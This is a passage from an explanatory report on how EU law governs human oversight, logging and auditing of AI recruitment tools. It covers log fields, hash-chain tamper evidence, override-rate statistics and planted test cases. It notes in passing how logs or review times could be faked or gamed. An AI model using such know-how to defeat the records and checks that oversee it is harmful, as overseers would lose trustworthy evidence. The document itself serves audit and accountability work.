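The other 200 errors remain among the 9,000 cases that nobody opens. Some of these will be mistakes the tool makes with full confidence, such as skipping half of a CV because of its layout. In recruitment, this also creates a legal problem, because the people whose files nobody reads have probably received solely automated decisions. An employer can catch some of the errors by adding a random sample of confident cases to the reviewers' queue, but this doesn't solve the legal problem for applicants outside the sample.

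A related approach is to give people and AI different parts of the decision. The tool might extract facts from CVs while recruiters judge what those facts are worth. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tried a fixed division of the work, and they found no significant benefit. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was one of the few features linked to better results compared with both people alone and the better of people or AI, though the analysis can't establish that it was the cause.

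### Green's critique of human oversight

Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Drawing on evidence about how well reviewers catch errors, he argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe to use.

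Green argues that human oversight is contradictory, because agencies adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. If agencies don't trust the algorithm without frequent corrections, Green argues, they should improve it or stop using it.

In his example from Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief has admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time. Suppose officers caught nine out of ten false matches and accepted every true one. Out of 100 matches, they would still act on about ten false ones and only four true ones, so the system would still be unfit for making arrests.

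But Green's argument is too strong as a general claim about human ability. The 2024 meta-analysis, published after his article, found that people improve on an AI when they are better at the task than it is. Sterz and colleagues call the evidence mixed and point to studies in which operators identified a system's errors. The evidence supports a narrower version of his claim, that nobody should assume a reviewer improves a tool's decisions without testing whether that is true.

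Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. Wilson and colleagues also ask for evidence of what the human in a given system achieves. They call claims about a human in the loop "humanwashing" when they make a system look safe without such evidence.

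### Is oversight still useful if it doesn't reduce errors?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it also aims to keep someone answerable for the decision and give the affected person somebody to appeal to. The experiments on accuracy don't refute this. A recruiter who is slightly less accurate than the tool can still explain a rejection, apologise for a mistake and reopen the case.

A reviewer who catches no errors might still be justified because she takes responsibility for the decision, but this defence works better under some laws than others. *Better together*, an article on fairness and oversight in the AI Act, points out that the Act requires human oversight primarily to reduce risks. The defence is therefore weak under Article 14. It is stronger under data protection law, which has always focused more on responsibility.

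Green argues that oversight can shift blame away from the people who made the important choices. After the arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The companies that supplied the technology also blamed the officers. Yet the police leadership had chosen to use a system that was almost always wrong. An employer would be doing the same in recruitment if it bought an untested tool, gave a recruiter 20 seconds per file and then held her responsible for the rejections.

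A recruiter who can't tell a good score from a bad one lacks the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for moral responsibility, even if the tool's explanations make her feel confident. Naming her as the person responsible gives applicants someone to contact, but only the employer and the vendor could have prevented the error.

The defence is strongest for appeals. Green objects that appeals burden people who have already suffered harm, that many of those people don't know how to appeal, and that reviewers judge algorithms badly. The last objection is the weakest, because none of the experiments above tested a reviewer who hears from the affected person. An applicant can tell the reviewer that the tool missed seven years of her experience, which is the kind of information the professionals in the Commission's experiment lacked. If people with good reason to complain are more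 likely to do so, contested cases will also contain a higher share of errors, and even mediocre reviewers reduce errors when that share is high.

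## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed?

To reconstruct a decision, an outsider needs to know what data went into the tool, which version of the tool processed it, what the tool produced, and which rule turned that output into an outcome. If a person took part, the outsider also needs to know what they saw, what they thought before seeing the tool's output, and what they changed. EU law specifies only a small part of this. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but for a recruitment tool it doesn't list what an entry must contain. Most of the rest follows from data protection law and from the explanations that employers owe the people they reject.

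The general term for this property is auditability, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines as the capacity of an AI system to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards. Auditability differs from explainability because an auditor can check a tool whose inner workings nobody can explain, for example by comparing a CV with the facts the tool extracted from it.

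### What the AI Act makes tools log

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for" logs, which are automatic records of events, throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

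Article 12 of the AI Act states the purposes of logging, but a vendor has to work out what the logs should contain. An entry that reads "application 4417 scored at 09:14" helps a supervisor notice that the tool has stalled, but it doesn't explain why the applicant got 31 points. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software for finding gaps in a company's compliance with the Act, treats six fields as mandatory: the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. It also flags logs that staff keep by hand, logs that cover only a sample of cases, and logs with no link to the version of the system. The list is sensible, but Article 12 contains no such list for recruitment tools, so a vendor that leaves out the operator's identity hasn't obviously broken the law.

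The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking a banned supporter's face out of a stadium crowd. The log must record at least the start and end of each use, the database against which the system checked people, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An auditor can then tell which two employees confirmed that a man was on the list. But the log need not include the employees' reasons, or the faces that produced no match, without which nobody can use it to estimate how many banned supporters the system missed.

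### How long the logs must last

Under Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* reproduces, providers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty. Both periods apply unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

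If the vendor runs the recruitment tool on its own servers, the employer may control none of the logs and so have none to keep, which is why it should secure access by contract. The vendor's instructions must at least describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act shows. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but they often lack proof that these cover the AI system and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

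Six months is short for reconstructing contested decisions. In the Uber case, the fine for automated deactivations came eight years after the first incidents. The 2026 amendments give the AI Office five years from an infringement to use its new powers against the companies it supervises, so a company could lawfully delete the relevant logs four and a half years before that deadline. The AI Office can order a company to retain documents, but the order can't recover those already deleted. An employer would be wise to keep records of individual decisions for as long as applicants can sue or complain, and to delete routine technical entries sooner.

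The amendments also let national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documentation through the authority that supervises the AI system. That authority can request it from the vendor or the employer where necessary. The person reading a log may therefore be a discrimination law specialist who knows very little about software, which is a reason to write entries in words as well as codes.

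### The duty to be able to prove it

The GDPR's accountability principle, in Article 5(2), requires the controller to follow the law's data protection principles and be able to demonstrate that it does, although the GDPR doesn't require automatic logs. This duty covers any tool that processes personal data, including the simple points formula that probably falls outside the AI Act. It already applies, whereas the AI Act's logging duties for recruitment tools start in December 2027. An employer that considers itself outside Article 22 because recruiters genuinely review each rejection needs evidence of those reviews. Uber lacked such evidence in the Amsterdam case.

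The evidence may also be spread across several companies. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that some workflows span multiple controllers and processors with no shared way to combine their evidence. In recruitment, the employer might hold the CV and the letter, the vendor might hold the score, and the developer of the underlying language model might hold the only record of which model version was used. A common reference number for each application would make these records much easier to match. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), when several AI agents share a decision, no single log captures all of it.

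### What must an employer be able to explain?

The leading case on explanations began when an Austrian operator refused a customer a mobile phone contract for EUR 10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court decided that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which people can request when a decision about them is solely automated. The court that had to enforce this decision was unsure what the company must hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU).

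In February 2025, the Court ruled in case C-203/22 that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that a complex formula or an algorithm is not a sufficient answer. The Court suggested that a company could instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company considers the information a trade secret, it must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

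The word "actually" matters for record-keeping. Suppose an applicant rejected in March asks for an explanation in September, and the vendor updated the tool in June. The employer needs the version, settings and cut-off that applied in March, not those in use in September, and the facts about her that the tool used. To tell her that nine years of experience instead of two would have raised her score from 31 to 58, someone must still be able to run the March version or must have stored that result at the time. The Court did not prescribe particular records, but it is hard to see how a company could comply without these.

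Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to an explanation to decisions in which a human took part. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, an affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR still governs solely automated rejections.

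To describe the tool's role, the employer has to know what the recruiter did with the score. The recruiter may have seen a score of 31 and rejected the applicant without opening the CV, or may have read the CV and decided against the applicant before the score appeared. The tool's log could be identical in both cases. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) gives businesses guidance on how to respond to these requests.

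It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists its starting date as 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendments postponed only parts of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which doesn't include Article 86. But the postponed parts include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and the grace period for tools already on the market covers the whole Act. A rejected applicant who relied on Article 86 in December 2026 would probably face both objections.

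### Recording the whole process

Cobbe, Lee and Singh proposed reviewability in 2021, drawing on how courts review official decisions. They treated automated decision-making as a process in which software is only one part, and divided it into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. Verma and colleagues summarise reviewability as requiring established procedures for technical and organisational documentation, and access to logs that give context about the system and its use. For the recruitment tool, the records would begin with the employer's reasons for buying it and end with what happened when an applicant complained.

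Even a complete log of the model may not show why an applicant was rejected. If the employer set the cut-off at 50 because it had enough staff to consider only 3,000 people, the log entry for an applicant who scored 49 won't include that reason. It is in the notes of the meeting where the employer chose the cut-off, before she applied.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* criticises current logs for a similar reason. These logs typically record inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The paper proposes that logs also record transfers of authority, when someone checked the system, and who owned the final decision. They would also record the system's declared role alongside the role it was observed to play. That comparison could show, for example, that an employer's "decision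 support" tool was in practice making the decisions.

According to the paper, a log without such information is insufficient under Article 12 when people and AI make high-risk decisions together. This reading is ambitious, because the article mentions human reviewers only for biometric identification. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more cautiously that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still be useless as evidence that effective oversight was possible, which is a matter for Article 14. The cautious reading fits the text better, but both readings lead to much the same design for a vendor whose customers will have to defend their decisions.

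### Provenance

Provenance is the record of where data and results came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, published a general model for it in 2013, called PROV. The model has entities (such as a CV, a data set or a score), activities (such as training a model or reviewing a file) and agents (people, organisations or software that bear some responsibility). Named relations connect them. For applicant 4417, with PROV's own terms in italics, the record might contain these links:

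- Her score of 31 *was generated by* the scoring run at 09:14.
- That run *used* her CV and model 4.2.
- Model 4.2 *was derived from* data set 12.
- The review of her file *was associated with* recruiter R17, who *acted on behalf of* the employer.

An auditor can follow these links from the score back to the hiring records behind it. If the vendor discovers that data set 12 labelled some successful employees as failures, it can use the same links to find every model trained on that data set and every applicant those models scored, and so work out which customers to warn.

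Much of this information comes from ordinary engineering practice. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends unique identifiers for data sets, tracking of experiments, and a run number that lets engineers reconstruct how they produced a model. PROV can link a decision to recruiter R17, but someone has to attach her explanation separately.

### The logging standard is nearly finished

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, should eventually give vendors more detail, but it appears to be unpublished as of early December. National standards bodies voted on a draft between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that it had reached the final-draft stage by early June, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence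 — AI system logging* still lists it as a final draft.

The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, refers to the international one, but only the European standard is meant to create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The European standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further along. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the European Commission published the reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal in October.

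VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German engineering association, summarises the draft of ISO/IEC 24970. Systems should write log entries during routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Entries should include times, the components involved, error details, and user IDs "where privacy permits". The draft requires no fixed format, but an annex gives a sample data structure.

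VDE says the log entries for human oversight cover "interventions by users or operators". A vendor that took this literally might record only overrides. If a recruiter then approved 6,980 of 7,000 proposed rejections, the log would contain entries for the 20 she overrode but nothing about the rest, such as how long she spent on them or whether she opened any of the CVs.

### Two records for one applicant

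Suppose applicant 4417 applies in March 2028 with a CV in two columns. The tool skips the second column, finds two years of experience instead of nine, and gives her 31 points. If nobody reviews the result, a complete record could look like this:

| Item | Automated record |
|---|---|
| Input | The original CV file, and the facts the tool extracted from it, including "experience: 2 years" |
| Data version | Data set 12, with hiring records from 2019 to 2026 |
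| Model version | Scoring model 4.2, with CV reader 3.1 |
| Settings | Language: English; job profile: version 5 |
| Cut-off | 50, approved by the head of recruitment on 28 February |
| Output | Score 31, with a range of 23 to 39 |
| Rule applied | Reject below the cut-off |
| Time | Scored on 4 March at 09:14:07; letter sent at 09:15:00 |

The record has to include both the original CV and the facts the tool extracted from it. The CV shows that the applicant has nine years of experience, but an auditor can't tell that the tool missed seven of them without seeing the extracted facts. If the auditor sees only the extracted facts, the rejection looks correct.

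Now suppose the employer holds the letter for a recruiter. The record keeps everything above except the time of the letter, and adds the following:

| Item | Additional entries in the human-guided record |
|---|---|
| What she saw, in order | 10:02:10 original CV; 10:04:35 score and extracted facts |
| Prior judgment | "Interview", noted at 10:04:20, before the score appeared |
| Changes | Experience corrected from 2 to 9 years; score recalculated from 31 to 58; outcome changed from "reject" to "interview" |
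| Reason | "The tool skipped the second column" |
| Authority | Recruiter R17, trained on model 4.2; may reverse any proposed rejection alone |
| Time spent | 4 minutes 12 seconds, until 10:06:22 |
| Effect | Rejection letter cancelled; invitation sent at 10:07:00 |

The order of the entries matters because a note of "reject" written 15 seconds after a score of 31 appears might be a reaction to that score, while one written 15 seconds before it can't be. The recruiter should also leave the same kind of record when she agrees with the tool, since otherwise a careful approval looks the same as a careless one.

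Existing lists of log fields cover parts of the second table. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a security standard from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, that requires audit logs of certain critical actions to include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. Such a log would show that R17 changed the decision at 10:06, but not whether she had read the CV. The IAPP article calls for a record of the reviewer's name and authority, what triggers her intervention, and who she can escalate a case to.

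Even the reviewer's identity can be hard to add later. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up Langfuse, open-source software for tracing what language-model applications do. This let the company's developers inspect inputs and outputs and diagnose errors that customers reported. But the system recorded use by customer organisation, not by individual, so the company couldn't tell who had checked a result. Recording individual users would require changes to the login and logging systems, and could conflict with data privacy. Article 12 doesn't clearly require a recruitment vendor to make these changes, but the vendor's customers might need them to prove that anyone reviewed a rejection.

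### The same for an analyst who chooses the model

Long before application 4417 arrives, someone has chosen the model that will score it. The vendor's analyst may accept whatever automated machine learning software recommends, or she may steer it. The example of the 5,000 past applicants, 400 of whom had incomplete records, gives these two records:

| Step | If the software chooses | If the analyst steers |
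|---|---|---|
| Data | Software version, data set version, 400 incomplete records deleted by default | She saw that 240 of the 400 belonged to people with career breaks, and kept all 400 |
| Variables | All 33 variables kept | She removed the postcode, because it can stand in for ethnic origin |
| Models | 12 models trained, with their settings, random starting values and test results | She compared the top two and read 30 CVs on which they disagreed |
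| Choice | Model 1, by the rule "highest accuracy" | Model 2, which is 0.4 percentage points less accurate but wrongly rejects fewer people with career breaks |
| Cut-off | 53, as the software recommended | 50, after she had tried 12 values; approved by the head of recruitment |
| Time and authority | Start and end of the run, and who started it | Time of each change, who made it, and who had to approve it |

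The analyst's record should include the options she tried and dropped. Suppose an unfair setting has a 5% chance of passing a fairness check by luck. If she tries 12 such settings and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. In practice she would test all 12 on much the same data, so the results would be related and the chance lower, though still well above 5%. An auditor who sees only the setting that passed can't account for how many she tried.

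She may also have good reasons that the software doesn't capture. If she kept the incomplete records because a colleague told her that the old database often lost dates, only a note can preserve that reason. One or two sentences for each important choice are probably enough.

### How to make tampering visible

A record is weak evidence if the organisation under investigation can quietly rewrite it. Tamper-evident logs don't prevent changes, but they make them detectable. They use a hash function, a calculation that turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry depends on both that entry and the fingerprint before it, so a change to one entry affects all the later ones:

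new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint, new entry)

A toy version that can be worked out by hand starts with a fingerprint of 5. Each new fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the new entry and dividing by 101. Suppose a recruiter spent 20 seconds on a file before rejecting the applicant, and the employer later changes this to 252 seconds to make the review look thorough.

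| Entry | Original log | Fingerprint | Altered log | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 31 | 7 × 5 + 31 = 66, remainder 66 | 31 | 66 |
| Seconds spent | 20 | 7 × 66 + 20 = 482, remainder 78 | 252 | 7 |
| Outcome (0 = reject) | 0 | 7 × 78 + 0 = 546, remainder 41 | 0 | 49 |

The outcome hasn't changed, but the final fingerprint is now 49 instead of 41. Anyone who noted the 41 at the time can tell that someone has altered the log.

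The toy version is easy to cheat because it has only 101 possible fingerprints. The employer could write 121 seconds instead of 252 and still get 41. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry that produces the same fingerprint.

The employer could still alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, so the chain only helps if someone outside the employer's control holds a recent fingerprint. The employer could send the latest fingerprint to an external auditor or the works council every evening. The recipient would learn nothing about the applicants from it, and any later change to the entries up to that evening would cause a mismatch.

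*Traccia* (2026) presents a platform that adds such fingerprints to the inputs and outputs of an AI system and links each automated decision to the person who approved it. The paper describes the stored evidence as a guaranteed faithful representation of the original interaction. That is true only if the system captured the interaction correctly, because a fingerprint can reveal only later changes. It can't show that the clock was wrong, that a colleague used R17's account, or that the software never logged an event.

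### When a rerun gives a different score

An auditor who runs the same model on the same CV may still not get 31 points again. Language models often choose their words partly at random. Even when they don't, small differences in the order in which computers add numbers can change an output. If the vendor uses another company's model over the internet, that company may have withdrawn the version by the time anyone complains.

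The record must therefore contain the original output, because a rerun can't replace it. A vendor that runs its own conventional scoring model can usually keep the model file and settings and reproduce the score exactly or almost exactly. For a language model, an auditor can run the same CV 20 times and see how much the scores vary. If all 20 scores lie between 27 and 35, the original 31 was typical and the rejection didn't depend on chance. If an applicant who scored 49 gets anything from 44 to 56, she could as easily have passed. The employer can run this test for applicants near the cut-off on the day of the decision, while the model is still available.

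### Reasons written afterwards

People often explain a decision after they have made it, and they may sincerely give a reason that had no influence on them. A recruiter who rejects someone because of a score of 31 can look through the CV, find a short stay at one employer, and write "unstable career". The time stamp will show that she wrote this before the rejection letter went out, but not that she would have overlooked the short stay if the score had been 80.

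A judgment that the recruiter records before seeing the score is better evidence, even if the employer collects such judgments only for a random sample of files. Specific reasons help more than general ones. An auditor can check "skipped the second column" against the CV, whereas "not a good fit" could apply to any file. Drop-down menus save time, but recruiters may just choose the first option. If the employer adds an explanation months later in response to a complaint, it should date the explanation and keep it separate from the original entry.

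### Privacy, surveillance and storage

The record for applicant 4417 contains her CV, possibly including sensitive facts, and a prediction about her suitability. Under the GDPR, organisations may collect only the data they need and keep it in identifiable form only as long as necessary. The GDPR also requires the employer to be able to prove what it did, even though it must eventually delete much of the evidence. A fixed retention schedule for each type of record is easier to defend than keeping everything in case it becomes useful.

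Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so personal data such as a CV are usually stored separately. The chain holds only a hash computed from the data and a long random number. When the retention period ends, the employer deletes the data and the random number. The chain can still be verified, and nobody can recover the CV by testing guesses against the hash.

Recruiters have privacy interests too. A log of what R17 opened, in what order and for how many seconds is a detailed record of her working day. Managers who use it to rank recruiters by speed will push them towards the hasty approvals that human review should prevent, and recruiters can get around a penalty for short review times by leaving files open unread. The employer could replace reviewers' names with codes, let only auditors and complaint handlers look up the names, and ban the use of the log in performance reviews.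 R17 would still be identifiable, so the GDPR would still protect her. In many countries, the employer would also have to involve the works council before introducing such a log.

Storage is cheap. If each CV takes 2 megabytes and each log entry 20 kilobytes, the records for 10,000 applications come to about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Video of the recruiters' screens would take far more space, perhaps 350 gigabytes for 350 hours of review, and would also capture private messages and other applicants' files. Organising the records is more work than storing them, because someone must be able to find everything about one application two years later without opening the records of other applicants.

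## How can an auditor tell whether the oversight works?

An auditor can tell whether human oversight works by giving reviewers cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. Policies and logs are easier to check, but a policy shows only that a procedure exists. Logs show at most that reviewers followed the procedure, and they can follow it exactly and still miss most of the tool's mistakes.

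New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's law on hiring tools, had a formal workbook for deciding whether employers complied, but its staff didn't use it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports this in its summary of a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The staff reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. An auditor who checked only whether the department had a procedure would have missed this failure. Using the workbook might have helped, but nobody knows how many of the 17 problems it would have revealed.

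### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to test compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. One is a checklist, in which the auditor turns each requirement into an item to tick. The items might be that the overseer has been told about automation bias, that she has had training, and that the tool has a stop button. A checklist is cheap and exposes obvious gaps, but a tick for training doesn't show that the overseer learned anything. The list could also grow indefinitely, with items on her skills or the length of her shifts, and it is unclear how often an auditor should repeat it.

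The alternative is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. This measures what Article 14 is meant to achieve, but it takes money and people who can run such studies. The results may not apply to other workplaces, and an employer might have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

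Neither method works well where there is no agreed right answer, as when definitions of fairness conflict. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. An employer can guard against this by setting a minimum acceptable catch rate before the test.

They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That condition seems too narrow. An employer with trained recruiters and a working stop button would clearly pass every item, and so would never find out that its recruiters miss most errors. It would be better to base the decision on the possible harm, and to run at least a small experiment on any tool that rejects people.

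If reviewers do badly, the auditor also needs to find out why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether her interventions work. If recruiters don't notice that the tool skipped half a CV, the auditor should first check whether their screen shows the CV at all.

### Why a 1% override rate can mean two things

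The override rate, the share of the tool's proposals that reviewers replace, is easy to calculate, but an auditor can learn very little from it alone. Suppose two employers each review 7,000 proposed rejections, and recruiters at both override 70, a rate of 1%.

| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections the tool proposed | 70 | 700 |
| Wrong rejections the recruiters reversed | 63 | 63 |
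| Correct rejections the recruiters reversed | 7 | 7 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 90% | 90% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 9% |
| Wrong rejections that remain | 7 | 637 |

Employer A has an excellent tool and attentive recruiters. Employer B has a much worse tool, and its recruiters miss more than nine in ten of its errors. If e is again the tool's error rate, d the catch rate and f the share of correct results wrongly reversed, then

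override rate = d × e + f × (1 − e)

The records give the auditor only the left side. She has to measure at least two of the three unknowns separately.

The share of overrides later upheld on review doesn't distinguish the two employers either, because it covers only the cases where a recruiter overrode the tool. It is still useful for spotting recruiters who reverse too many correct results.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the tool's measured error rate. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with known errors isn't really reviewing. This is fair if the operator has reviewed enough cases. With an error rate of 1%, a batch of 20 files contains no errors 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), so a recruiter who reviews 20 files and overrides nothing may have made no mistakes. The chance that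 300 files contain no errors is about 5%.

### What other records can show

**Time per case** can expose a superficial review, but it can't prove a careful one, since a recruiter may have a file open for four minutes while she takes a phone call. The median is a better figure than the average to compare with the time a proper review takes, because an average can hide rushed reviews. A recruiter who spends 20 seconds on three-quarters of her files and 11 minutes on the rest averages three minutes per file, but her median is 20 seconds.

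**Agreement between independent reviewers** shows whether they apply the same standard. Two recruiters judge the same files without seeing the score or each other's decisions. If each of them rejects 95% of applicants, they will agree on 90.5% by chance alone (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

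If the recruiters agree on 94% of files, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.37, which indicates much weaker agreement than the 94% suggests. When agreement is this weak, the auditor can't easily tell which overrides are right. Even strong agreement wouldn't prove the overrides right, because both recruiters may share the same prejudice against career breaks.

**Appeals** reveal errors that everyone inside the organisation missed. Suppose 350 of the 7,000 rejected applicants appeal and 70 of them succeed. The employer then knows that at least 1% of the rejections were wrong. The true share may be higher, because 6,650 people didn't appeal and some of them may not have known that they could. The 20% success rate among appeals can't be applied to all rejections, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal.

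An employer can learn more by recording when each error was found. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track whether defects in AI-generated work were found during review, after it, or only once the work was in use. If recruiters found 60 errors before the letters went out and applicants reported another 40 afterwards, the review caught at most 60% of the tool's errors, since others may never have been found.

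*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of human control while weakening it in practice. It suggests looking at how often reviewers escalate cases or report near misses, and whether they were able to change outcomes. An auditor can check the last point by tracing what finally happened to the applicants in the 70 overrides. If a manager quietly rejected 40 of them again, the recruiters had less authority than the policy stated.

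### Planted cases with known answers

Airports measure how many threats their baggage screeners catch during ordinary work, without anyone carrying a weapon through the checkpoint. Threat image projection software inserts a fictional gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the software displays a message that the image was fictional. If she lets the bag through, it displays a message that she missed a threat.

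The fictional images also make threats less rare, which matters because people often miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A 2013 study found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more threats when threats were rare.

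A recruiter who checks a very accurate tool faces much the same problem. An employer could add fictional applications to her queue, such as one from a well-qualified nurse whose experience the tool has misread, and count how many of these errors the recruiter catches. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting errors to keep reviewers in practice and to measure their catch rate over time. These aims conflict slightly, because planted cases may make recruiters more alert. If they do, a single test will overstate how well recruiters perform in months without planted cases, so the employer should plant a few all year round.

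People who expect more errors may also see errors that aren't there. A recruiter who overrides every rejection would catch all the planted cases, so the auditor also needs to include files that the tool rejected correctly and count how many of those the recruiter reverses.

The comparison with airports is limited because two careful recruiters may disagree about whether an applicant deserves an interview, whereas screeners can agree on what counts as a gun. Planted cases work best for errors that a reader can verify, such as seven missing years of experience. They are much less useful for testing whether a recruiter notices that the tool undervalues people with career breaks. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) studied the use of fictional threat images to assess individual screeners and recommended a large and representative image library. An employer likewise needs several kinds of error, because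 recruiters who have learned to look for two-column CVs may miss other errors.

Auditors can also test a complaints process with planted cases. The Comptroller's auditors in New York made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline. DLA Piper reports that the hotline misrouted 75% of the calls and that these never reached the department. The department relied on complaints to find violations, so the lack of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying.

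### How many planted cases are enough?

To estimate a catch rate p to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / 0.10²

The result is largest, at 96.04, when p is 50%, so 97 planted cases are enough whatever the true catch rate is. If the auditor expects a catch rate of about 80%, 62 are enough. Halving the margin to five points raises the number needed from 97 to 385.

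Suppose the recruiters catch 58 of the 97. Their catch rate is about 60%, with a range of 50% to 70%. If the tool wrongly rejects 280 of the 7,000 applicants, the recruiters would miss about 112 of those 280, with a plausible range of 84 to 140.

That figure is for the whole team, and individual recruiters can differ widely. If four recruiters each catch 90% of errors and a fifth catches none, the team's rate with equal workloads is 72%. To measure each recruiter's rate to within ten points, the employer would need 485 planted cases in total. Even then, the margin on the difference between any two recruiters would be about 14 points, so the employer should not rank them by small gaps. The same arithmetic applies to each type of error the auditor wants to measure separately.

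The auditor needs a more precise estimate of how often recruiters reverse correct results, since even a low rate can add hundreds of errors. If the rate is around 5%, she needs about 457 correctly rejected files to estimate it to within two percentage points. She can use ordinary files once other recruiters have confirmed that the rejections were right.

### Side effects and ethics of planted cases

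Reviewing 97 planted cases at three minutes each takes nearly five hours that recruiters could have spent on real applicants. A fictional candidate could also push a real one off the shortlist, so the employer has to remove the planted cases before it compares candidates. It should also keep them out of its hiring statistics and the tool's training data.

The employer should never give a real applicant a wrong score as a test, because she would lose her chance at the job if the recruiter missed the error. Adding fictional applicants to the live queue is less risky, but it still departs from AESIA's advice to keep deliberate errors in test environments. An employer that follows the advice strictly has to test recruiters outside the live queue and accept that the results will probably overstate how well they catch errors.

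Tricking recruiters with fictional applications may also be unfair. The employer can tell them that the queue will contain some, without saying which, as airports do with their screeners. Recruiters who expect punishment for a miss have a reason to warn each other about planted files or to override anything that looks slightly odd. Their results are also personal data. The employer could reduce these problems by using only team results and showing each recruiter her own misses in private, but might still need to act on someone who catches almost nothing.

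### How to audit decisions that nobody reviewed

If the tool rejects all 7,000 applicants by itself, there is no reviewer to test, so the auditor has to test the decisions.

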